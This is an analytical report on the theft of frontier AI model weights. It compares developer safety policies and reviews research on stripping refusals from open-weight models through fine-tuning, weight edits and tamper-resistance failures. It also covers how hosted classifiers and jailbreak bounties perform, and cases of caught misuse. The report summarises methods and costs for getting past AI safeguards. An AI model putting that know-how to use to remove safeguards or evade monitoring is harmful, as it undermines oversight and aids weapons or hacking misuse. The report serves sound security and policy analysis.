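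Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons between February and July, and this change matters more for theft. According to The Next Web, the company now says its models may give significant uplift to people who might try to make such weapons, but don't meet the threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applied the threshold to models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as teams of experts with moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July, version 3.4 (2026) applied it to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The new wording is broader in one way, since it also covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19.

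Both versions recommend that developers of models above the threshold make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights would make such a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thought this would probably take security of about RAND's SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers. A model that gives significant uplift may have met the February threshold and needed that level of security, even though it doesn't meet the July one. Whatever the threshold, significant uplift makes it harder to argue that a model would be harmless if stolen.

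Anthropic's security was not at that level. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company's security appendix. Anthropic aims to keep out cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who exploit previously unknown flaws, and it believes that no leading developer's protections do. The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are.

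These limits also matter for models that Anthropic does not sell. The company disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticized Anthropic for leaving state attackers out of its security goals.

### Whether closing other routes encourages theft

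*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also summarizes three reasons the company gives for expecting weight security to get harder. First, Anthropic is spreading its computing across more providers, some with less mature security than others. Second, models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers become more sophisticated. Third, in the blogger's paraphrase, theft becomes more attractive as stricter customer checks, limits on zero data retention and defenses against distillation make it harder to use the model without safeguards.

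This is ordinary reasoning about substitutes, and nobody has measured the effect. But if it is right, better deployment safeguards could raise the chance of theft, and an analyst could no longer treat the two as separate inputs. In the invented example, raising the share of attempts that deployment safeguards stop from 95% to 99% cut the expected number of successes from 5.8 to 4.4. That assumed the chance of theft stayed at 10%. If the stricter safeguards pushed it up to about 13.6%, the expected number would be back at 5.8:

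40 × [0.864 × 0.01 + 0.136] ≈ 5.8

A rise of less than four percentage points would therefore cancel the whole benefit.

The size of the effect depends on who is blocked. A lone non-expert whose questions about a weapon keep getting blocked is unlikely to break into Anthropic's network instead. A well-funded AI company that can no longer distill Claude might have the skills to try, or the support of a government that has them.

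Anthropic's defenses against distillation target that second group. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful distillation attack as one in which the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that make the attacker's model better at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. To prevent this, Anthropic shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the passages Claude writes between uses of software tools. When Anthropic trained models on transcripts with these defenses applied, the models gained clearly less at coding and hacking, though the biology results were mixed. The company described the defenses as not yet highly robust. By mid-July they covered only Claude Fable 5, so they may not have changed many attackers' plans.

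If blocking distillation pushes some attackers toward stealing weights, they are probably mostly the ones that Anthropic's weight security is least able to stop. That is a reason for developers to strengthen weight security whenever they tighten access, but not a good reason to leave distillation open. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so each attack the company prevents may mean one fewer unrestricted model.

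### Anthropic's recommendations, OpenAI's framework and the law

In version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that all leading developers account for theft. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. To prevent misuse through products, Anthropic recommends restricting the model's behavior or acting quickly against violations, with evidence that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures. It also recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

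The recommendations get stricter as models become more capable. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, a developer's argument should also cover users backed by the most capable states. Even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should not be able to use the model to cause a catastrophe.

These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the highest level, it promises ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had prototyped how its main workflows and infrastructure would look under extreme security practices, but the prototype doesn't protect the models the company runs today.

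OpenAI has two overlapping policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes how it manages the most serious risks, including where it does more than the law requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not replace the first policy, explains how it meets its legal obligations, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

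Like Google, OpenAI keeps the two kinds of measure apart. Its section on safety mitigations discusses classifiers, monitoring and investigations, while a separate section on security covers encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and restrictions on outgoing traffic. OpenAI never explains what theft would do to the safety mitigations. It does promise to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Weight theft is an obvious example, but OpenAI does not mention it there.

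The legal rules also cover both safeguards and security. OpenAI says its framework under the EU code must describe how it assesses and reduces severe risks and how it provides adequate cybersecurity for its models. It says California requires it to document how it manages, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to report certain safety incidents. As OpenAI describes them, neither set of rules requires a developer to work out which of its safeguards would still function after a theft, so a company could describe excellent classifiers and excellent weight security and leave readers to work that out themselves.

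### One rating for two different risks

Readers could easily confuse which protection addresses which risk, even when the company has not. In the summary of its February report, Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed classifiers, customer vetting, searches for jailbreaks and controls against weight theft together as ASL-3 protections. Anthropic matched these protections to specific routes only in a list of eight routes more than 60 pages later, and it gave no probability for any route.

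Readers therefore can't tell how much of the remaining risk comes from theft, or how much improving the classifiers would reduce the total. It would be clearer to give one rating for the hosted model, another for a stolen copy, and a separate judgment about the chance of theft.

OpenAI leaves a different gap in its discussion of harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and covert propaganda campaigns. The company believes measures around the model, such as monitoring after release, may be the best way to deal with this danger. That monitoring would not cover a stolen copy, and OpenAI does not claim it would, but the company names no other defense against someone who generates propaganda with stolen weights.

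### Where the policies rely on outside defenses

Google names other defenses and uses them to decide how much weight security is enough. It expects "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" to limit the damage if a model with strong hacking abilities is stolen. It therefore considers security above level 2+ probably not worth the harm to innovation, even though such a model might interest well-resourced states. It reasons similarly about manipulation, because it expects harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself. For some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it warns that theft could be highly damaging because defenses are difficult to build.

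Google is right to consider external defenses, but it gives no evidence of how well or how quickly they would work. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment gives one reason for doubt, because the attacks were ready before users received the updates. If external defenses prove weaker than Google expects, a stolen model will do more damage, and Google will also have done less to prevent the theft because it was counting on those defenses.

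Google also recommends the same security level, 2+, for models that could help with biological weapons and for models that could help with hacking, despite the differences it describes. Given its concern about weak defenses, it should recommend more security for the first group. It doesn't, partly because its reasoning leaves out thieves who share the weights, as in Anthropic's route 6.

Anthropic and OpenAI mention outside defenses mainly to explain which dangers they study first. Anthropic gives chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats, and notes that anyone building a nuclear weapon would need fissile material and specialized equipment and would run into legal controls. A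 thief with the weights would face the same obstacles. Neither company estimates how much harm those obstacles would prevent after a theft.

Anthropic also proposes ways to strengthen defenses outside the company. In its scaling policy, it promises to identify the most concerning ways someone could make a novel weapon and to recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them early. In a June proposal for AI rules, Anthropic (2026) classed the unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, listed separately from incidents that have already caused harm. Early warning would matter because materials suppliers, health agencies and hospital security teams can't prepare for a stolen model unless someone tells them about the theft.

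## Experiments on safeguards stored in the weights

Developers don't say in their policies how long refusal training and other built-in safeguards would last after a theft. Researchers have measured this on open-weight models and cheaply removed the refusals of nearly every model they tried, often with little damage to its other abilities. Safeguards built to resist removal have mostly failed when other researchers tested them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has held up better, though attackers can get around that too.

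### Why trained refusals are shallow

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns facts about almost every subject, including chemistry and microbiology. In the second, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow some instructions and refuse others. The second stage changes whether the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

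*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more training on a related task can bring a hidden ability back. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites another finding, that a single pattern in a model's internal calculations largely controls whether it refuses.

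Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore has to change one general tendency. The three broad ways to do this are to train the model a little more, edit its weights without training, or interfere with it while it runs.

### What removal costs

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* describes an early experiment from 2023, when Llama 2 was the leading open-weight model. A small team retrained the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, on one graphics chip for less than $200. Retraining reduced the number of refusals from 618 to 3 on a set of 783 harmful requests, and the model's scores on two general tests each rose by about one percentage point. The team counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, so the result doesn't show that the other 780 answers were correct or useful.

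That is a real gap in the evidence, because a model that agrees to help with a weapon may still get the science wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured knowledge and refusal separately. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, but they call for knowledge close to what an attacker would need. A model's accuracy is the share it gets right. For refusal, the team put together 1,111 openly dangerous requests. A model's compliance is the share it answers. They then defined:

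effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model's effective dangerous capability is its accuracy on the test questions multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and doesn't change accuracy, the product rises to about 0.81, so the safety gap is about 0.77.

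Those numbers are close to the extremes that Dombrowski and colleagues measured in Meta's Llama 3 family. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for a model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for one with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards barely changed these scores. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

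The safety gap widened as the models got larger, in both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. With safeguards on, the product stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models whatever their size, because the larger ones knew more but still refused. Removing the refusals made that extra knowledge available to anyone who asked. A developer that tested its models only with safeguards on might therefore see almost no change as size increased, even though theft was becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's weapon-planning trial avoided this mistake by using versions of Claude without safeguards.

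The product is still a rough measure. A model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of the four-choice questions right by guessing, so it could score nearly 0.25 by complying with everything. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions. If a model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, the product overstates the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge.

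Removing the safeguards can also damage the model. In the same experiments, retraining typically lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. To account for this damage, they counted an attempt only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. An automatic grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering.

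The 90% rule made the test more realistic. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and looked only for the most harmful answers, one form of retraining cut Qwen3-8B's score on the general test from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may comply with any request but be of little use to an attacker. Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless training material, and they also weakened refusals. A thief who retrained a stolen model for an ordinary commercial purpose could therefore remove part of its safeguards by accident.

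Safeguards are not consistently harder to remove from newer models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, using direct edits to the weights and a fixed amount of effort. With one group of methods, the newer model's refusal rate after the edits ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a different method, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. The outcome depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort allowed, so a thief who did badly with one method would have reason to try another. Some of these comparisons rest on a single run, and because effort was fixed, they don't show what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

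Only one person has to remove the refusals. Once somebody shares a copy without them, even the least skilled attackers have a model that doesn't refuse. Sharing it would end any protection that refusals still gave after a theft, as in one version of the invented example.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that would survive retraining. Their method, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then rehearses the attack. The training program simulates an attacker retraining the model and measures how well the safeguard holds up. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack will achieve less next time. In simplified form, the program tries to make this sum as small as possible:

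*a* × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two goals. If *b* were zero, the program could succeed by filling the weights with noise, because a ruined model has no dangerous knowledge to recover.

The main version of TAR hides knowledge instead of training the model to refuse. Tamirisa and colleagues tested it on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, against up to 26 retraining attacks. By default, an attack ran for 500 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The table gives the share of WMDP questions that the model answered correctly, where guessing would get 25%. RMU is an earlier method of hiding knowledge.

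| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before the attacks | TAR after the attacks (average) | RMU after the attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

Before the attacks, RMU also hid the biology and chemistry knowledge well, but retraining brought nearly all of it back. With TAR, most of it stayed hidden, but the model's score on a test of other subjects fell by about 11 percentage points. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After tampering, 64% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 73% for ordinary refusal training.

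These results are averages over many attacks, and a thief only needs one that works. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of TAR's own attacks on its published biology model, five times each, changing only the random choices in the retraining. The results varied widely, and the best run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%, close to that of the model with no safeguard. A thief could also repeat an attack and keep the best copy. With slightly different settings, the attack succeeded much more consistently. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists 5,000 steps of retraining, while the current version of the TAR paper claims hundreds.

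An earlier release of the TAR biology model had kept much of its knowledge. It scored about 25% in the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers. The later release fixed that problem but was badly damaged in other ways. Its score fell from 74% to 5% on math word problems and from 55% to 21% on programming. It often replied with nonsense to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also answered harmful requests on other subjects more often, 32% instead of 22% on one test. A company could not sell a model like that, so few developers would accept this kind of protection even if it worked.

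Qi and colleagues argue that claims about a model's durability should be as specific about the attacks they cover as the ratings on safes are. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Hossain and colleagues later applied seven hardening methods, including TAR, to three models. No method withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Two methods cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet tampering still made those models comply with harmful requests. Some methods helped against deliberately weak attacks. After careful tuning, one reduced the harm score after a weak attack on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could stop a casual user, or a business that strips refusals by accident, but it would do little to stop someone skilled enough to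 steal a leading developer's weights.

These tests mostly involve retraining, but an attacker may not need to retrain the model. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and another safeguard, SEAM, on models with up to 8 billion weights. SEAM is meant to ruin a model's general abilities if someone retrains it for harmful uses. The two attack methods they used need little compute and no training, so they don't trigger that damage. On the largest model, the stronger method raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the test.

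TAR did better, but it is hard to tell by how much. On one test, the success rate rose from 5% to 26%. On another it started at 29%, and Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack. They also counted a request as successful if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, which favors the attacker. Ten variations chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average, so an attacker wouldn't need to search for very long. Kuo and colleagues then trained models to resist this kind of attack, but that lowered success rates by only 10% to 20%.

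*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same weakness in three other open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Safeguards meant to resist retraining failed against methods that require fewer resources and no retraining, which someone who holds the weights can use instead.

Developers of hardening methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance confirmed by outside testers lasted only several hundred steps. They also found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025.

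### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and similar methods try to hide something the model has already learned, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms. In the more selective version, a classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total.

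Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

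O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. If that knowledge had only been suppressed in the filtered models, the extra training might have restored it, as it did in the models with circuit breaking.

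A gap in a model's knowledge lasts longer than trained refusal because an attacker has to supply much more information to undo it. Training a model on a few examples of answering harmful requests can make it answer harmful requests on other subjects too. But training it to be helpful, however extensive, won't teach it a fact missing from its training data, such as the boiling point of a substance, unless it can infer that fact from what it already knows. The attacker has to find the missing facts, collect enough text that contains them, and train the model on that text.

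Researchers disagree about how much this would hinder an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training text. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They suggest that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, write that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for training text would slow an attacker.

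Whether a thief can restore filtered biology knowledge to a stolen model depends on the thief's expertise. A lone non-expert could not write the missing material, because that is the help they wanted from the model. A government weapons program could, but it would need the model less. Anthropic has warned that a sophisticated thief might restore filtered knowledge. The worst case for filtering is that an expert group does this and publishes the result, because non-experts could then use it.

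An attacker can also give the model documents to read instead of retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and supplied the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered the questions well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. But none of the defenses resisted retraining combined with supplied documents.

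O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the documents could read them. This argument is persuasive when one page contains the answer, but weaker when a project depends on hundreds of technical papers that a non-expert could not follow. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with no background in a subject may, like a human non-expert, be worse at finding and using documents about it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would show how well filtering protects against a thief whose copy can search the internet.

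Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Removing most of the text on a scientific field can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, and a developer that sells coding tools could hardly remove everything about software flaws. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for hacking as an open question. Filtering can fail even for dangerous science. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective when they tried it on gpt-oss.

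Developers can't apply filtering to a model they have already trained, because filtering happens before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the training text. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the test, perhaps because even false biology taught them which answers looked plausible.

A closed developer could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could still get useful answers, but a thief who took only the weights would have to steal the database as well or rebuild it from other sources. Of the ideas tested or proposed in this research, this one is best suited to defending against theft, because it keeps the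 sensitive knowledge out of the file that the thief copies.

### Encryption, hardware binding and fingerprints

A developer can also try to make a copied file useless by encrypting the weights in storage. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, so an intruder with enough control over the server could steal the key or copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

Hardware binding is meant to make stolen weights harder to use. The developer encrypts the model and stores the keys in secure chips, so that it runs only on approved equipment. A thief who copied the encrypted file to another machine could not use it. But a thief who also stole the keys, or found a way to read the weights after decryption, could run the model on other hardware. Hardware binding is therefore a form of weight security, like encryption.

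Casper and colleagues discuss hardware binding as a way to release a model in stages, but expect it to be useful only in niche cases, partly because it needs specialized chips. They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. A developer could hand out an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, so someone with the whole file would still need the developer's cooperation for every request. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but the largest Llama 3 model is thousands of times bigger.

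A developer could also split the model so that no single machine holds all of it, for example by keeping some layers on its own servers and letting customers run the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker who has most of the model can easily reconstruct a small missing part. Nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the developer holds back a larger share.

A fingerprint, or watermark, is a hidden mark that helps a developer recognize its model after someone has copied it. One kind is a faint pattern in the weights. Another is an unusual response that the developer trains the model to give to a secret prompt. The developer can check for this response without seeing the weights. If each customer or partner receives a copy with a different mark, the developer can also use the mark to find where a leak started, as Mistral did when it traced a leaked model to a customer. Some watermarks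 depend on the software that picks the model's words instead of on the weights, so a thief can avoid them by running the model with other software.

Investigators can use statistical tests to judge whether two models came from separate training runs, even without a planted mark. A developer that found a suspicious model could use these tests to compare it with the developer's own model. Searching for unknown copies is much harder because a large sharing site may receive thousands of new models a day, and comparing them all would take millions of tests.

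Retraining a model, compressing it or merging it with another can make a watermark undetectable, and a thief might do any of these for other reasons. Some watermarks survive many such changes, but distillation or a combination of methods can still defeat them. Matches can also be false, so a match may need other supporting evidence. A fingerprint helps only if somebody finds the copy, and it does not limit what the model will answer.

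### How far the results apply to a stolen frontier model

None of these experiments used the weights of a leading closed model. Most used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. In a few extra tests by Hossain and colleagues, tampering worked at least as well on larger models. One kind of retraining gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. The largest model in these studies was the Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. Dombrowski and colleagues could not remove its safeguards with their standard software on eight high-end chips, so they retrained a compressed copy instead.

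A thief with a model that size would therefore need more equipment than the 2023 team, which used a single chip. But the thief already needs enough chips to run the model, and the results don't suggest that size alone protects refusals. More recently, Anthropic's researchers also used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a much newer model.

Outsiders can't rule out that a closed developer has a stronger built-in safeguard it has never published. But Anthropic didn't mention one when it argued that stolen weights posed little risk, even though one would have supported its argument.

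The results on filtering are harder to extend to frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. The researchers stopped training the models soon after they passed 50% on the standard biology test, and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. A frontier model may need fewer examples to learn something new, and it might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science that the filter left in. Either ability would make the filtered knowledge easier to restore. O'Brien and colleagues leave tests on larger and more capable models to future work.

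## What hosted services catch, and why it depends on hosting

A thief can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so the main protections lost in a theft are the classifiers, monitoring and account controls around the hosted model. Anthropic has published figures on how well these work and has disclosed some of their failures. Most of this evidence comes from the company itself, and it includes only the misuse the company noticed.

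### Two products from one set of weights

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two models have the same weights. They differ in their classifiers, which run outside the weights.

When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, Anthropic's apps pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal by default. The check for hacking has two stages. A program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers that the model calculates as it works, and passes anything suspicious to a language model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. The probe is not part of the model's weights,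 so a thief can run the model without it.

Anthropic switches these classifiers on or off for different groups of users:

| Version | Users | Hacking classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Vetted defenders | Off | On |
| Version for biology research | Vetted researchers | On | Off |
| Stolen copy | Anyone the thief chooses | Off | Off |

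One of Anthropic's tests shows roughly how much hacking ability the classifiers block. Anthropic gave its models a collection of Firefox crashes and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic didn't report a score for Fable, whose classifiers fired so consistently on hacking tests that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A member of the public who asked Fable for this kind of attack would get help from Opus 4.8, but someone who stole Fable's weights would have the model that succeeded 88.4% of the time. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so these figures don't measure the chance of breaking into a real browser.

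In a similar test on the Chrome browser, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Without classifiers, Mythos 5 gave a harmless answer to 97.1% of single harmful requests covering 16 subjects and seven languages. Fable, with its classifiers running, did no better, at 96.9%. Refusal training therefore handles most openly harmful requests. But Mythos 5 still had its trained refusals during the Firefox test and built 221 working attacks when testers asked for them, so a thief who wanted the model for hacking might not need to remove its refusals.

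### How hard the classifiers are to get past

Anthropic's longest record is on biological weapons. It knew of no public universal jailbreak that had worked in that area between May 2025 and February 2026. The outside firms it pays to search hidden forums and black markets found none either, though Anthropic admits they may not have gotten into the right places.

The company also pays hackers to attack the classifiers through a bounty program, which averaged more than 100 participants a month during this period. Each gets free access to a model and tries to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions. Anthropic watches the attempts and trains its classifiers on them. The hackers and other outside testers found jailbreaks, and by February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It wrote that the fixes had taken longer than it hoped, but didn't say how long they took.

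A record of publicly known jailbreaks is weak evidence about secret ones, and an attacker who found a good one would have every reason to keep quiet. Some testers are also much better than others at finding jailbreaks. The blogger thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute finds new ones far more effectively than the company's other sources.

AISI's tests of Fable's hacking safeguards support that view. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past nearly identical safeguards on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task, and no universal one. AISI's team needed only a few hours to get Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an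 attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one.

The contest rules favored the defense because contestants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, got Fable to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

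Hosting also lets the developer repair a weakness after release, and a stolen copy would miss the repair. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do the same, so the bypass did not give anyone access to Fable's special abilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and announced on June 30 that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

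The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. Fable's safeguards were already broad enough to hinder independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on one programming test, ProgramBench, while Anthropic put it at under 5% of sessions in ordinary use. The testers' complaints are independent evidence that the classifiers are triggered often.

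A broad classifier is useful in biology because legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A narrower classifier would bother fewer scientists, but it would also be easier for such attackers to evade.

### What exposed the users who were caught

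Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it is a poor measure of dangerous misuse.

The company's child-safety figures are more informative because they show how each report was detected. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, in which a program computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect abuse images that have not yet been catalogued. If someone ran a stolen model on a private server, nobody would be checking that person's files against the known images.

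Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more sophisticated users whom the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matched public reports about Midnight Blizzard, an espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude at every stage. AI agents tested the operator's malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it no longer was.

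Anthropic's case study describes what its investigators saw, but not the alert that first led them to the operator. Because the operator was using a hosted model, the investigators could see the operator's plans, the commands Claude ran on victims' computers, and the instructions for rebuilding the software. If the operator had used stolen weights, this material would have stayed on the operator's own machines.

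Other evidence would have survived. The operator broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malicious software, a method that Microsoft described separately in July. The altered network settings, phishing emails and infected phones were on other people's systems, where victims and security firms could find them whichever model the operator used. Without Anthropic's records, investigators would have had to piece the operation together from that evidence.

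A second case involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They stole keys to AI services from their victims' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A single request made with a stolen key may look like a customer's normal security work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog commentary, describes similar cases in which attackers used a customer's account or key against that customer. According to the commentary, Anthropic caught several only by comparing many requests over time.

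That kind of detection requires stored records. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. This was a change of emphasis from February, when Anthropic wrote that it was giving less priority to reviewing traffic afterward for signs of help with biological and chemical weapons, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

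| Misuse | Evidence on the hosted service | On a private server |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Match with a list of fingerprints | Nobody compares the files |
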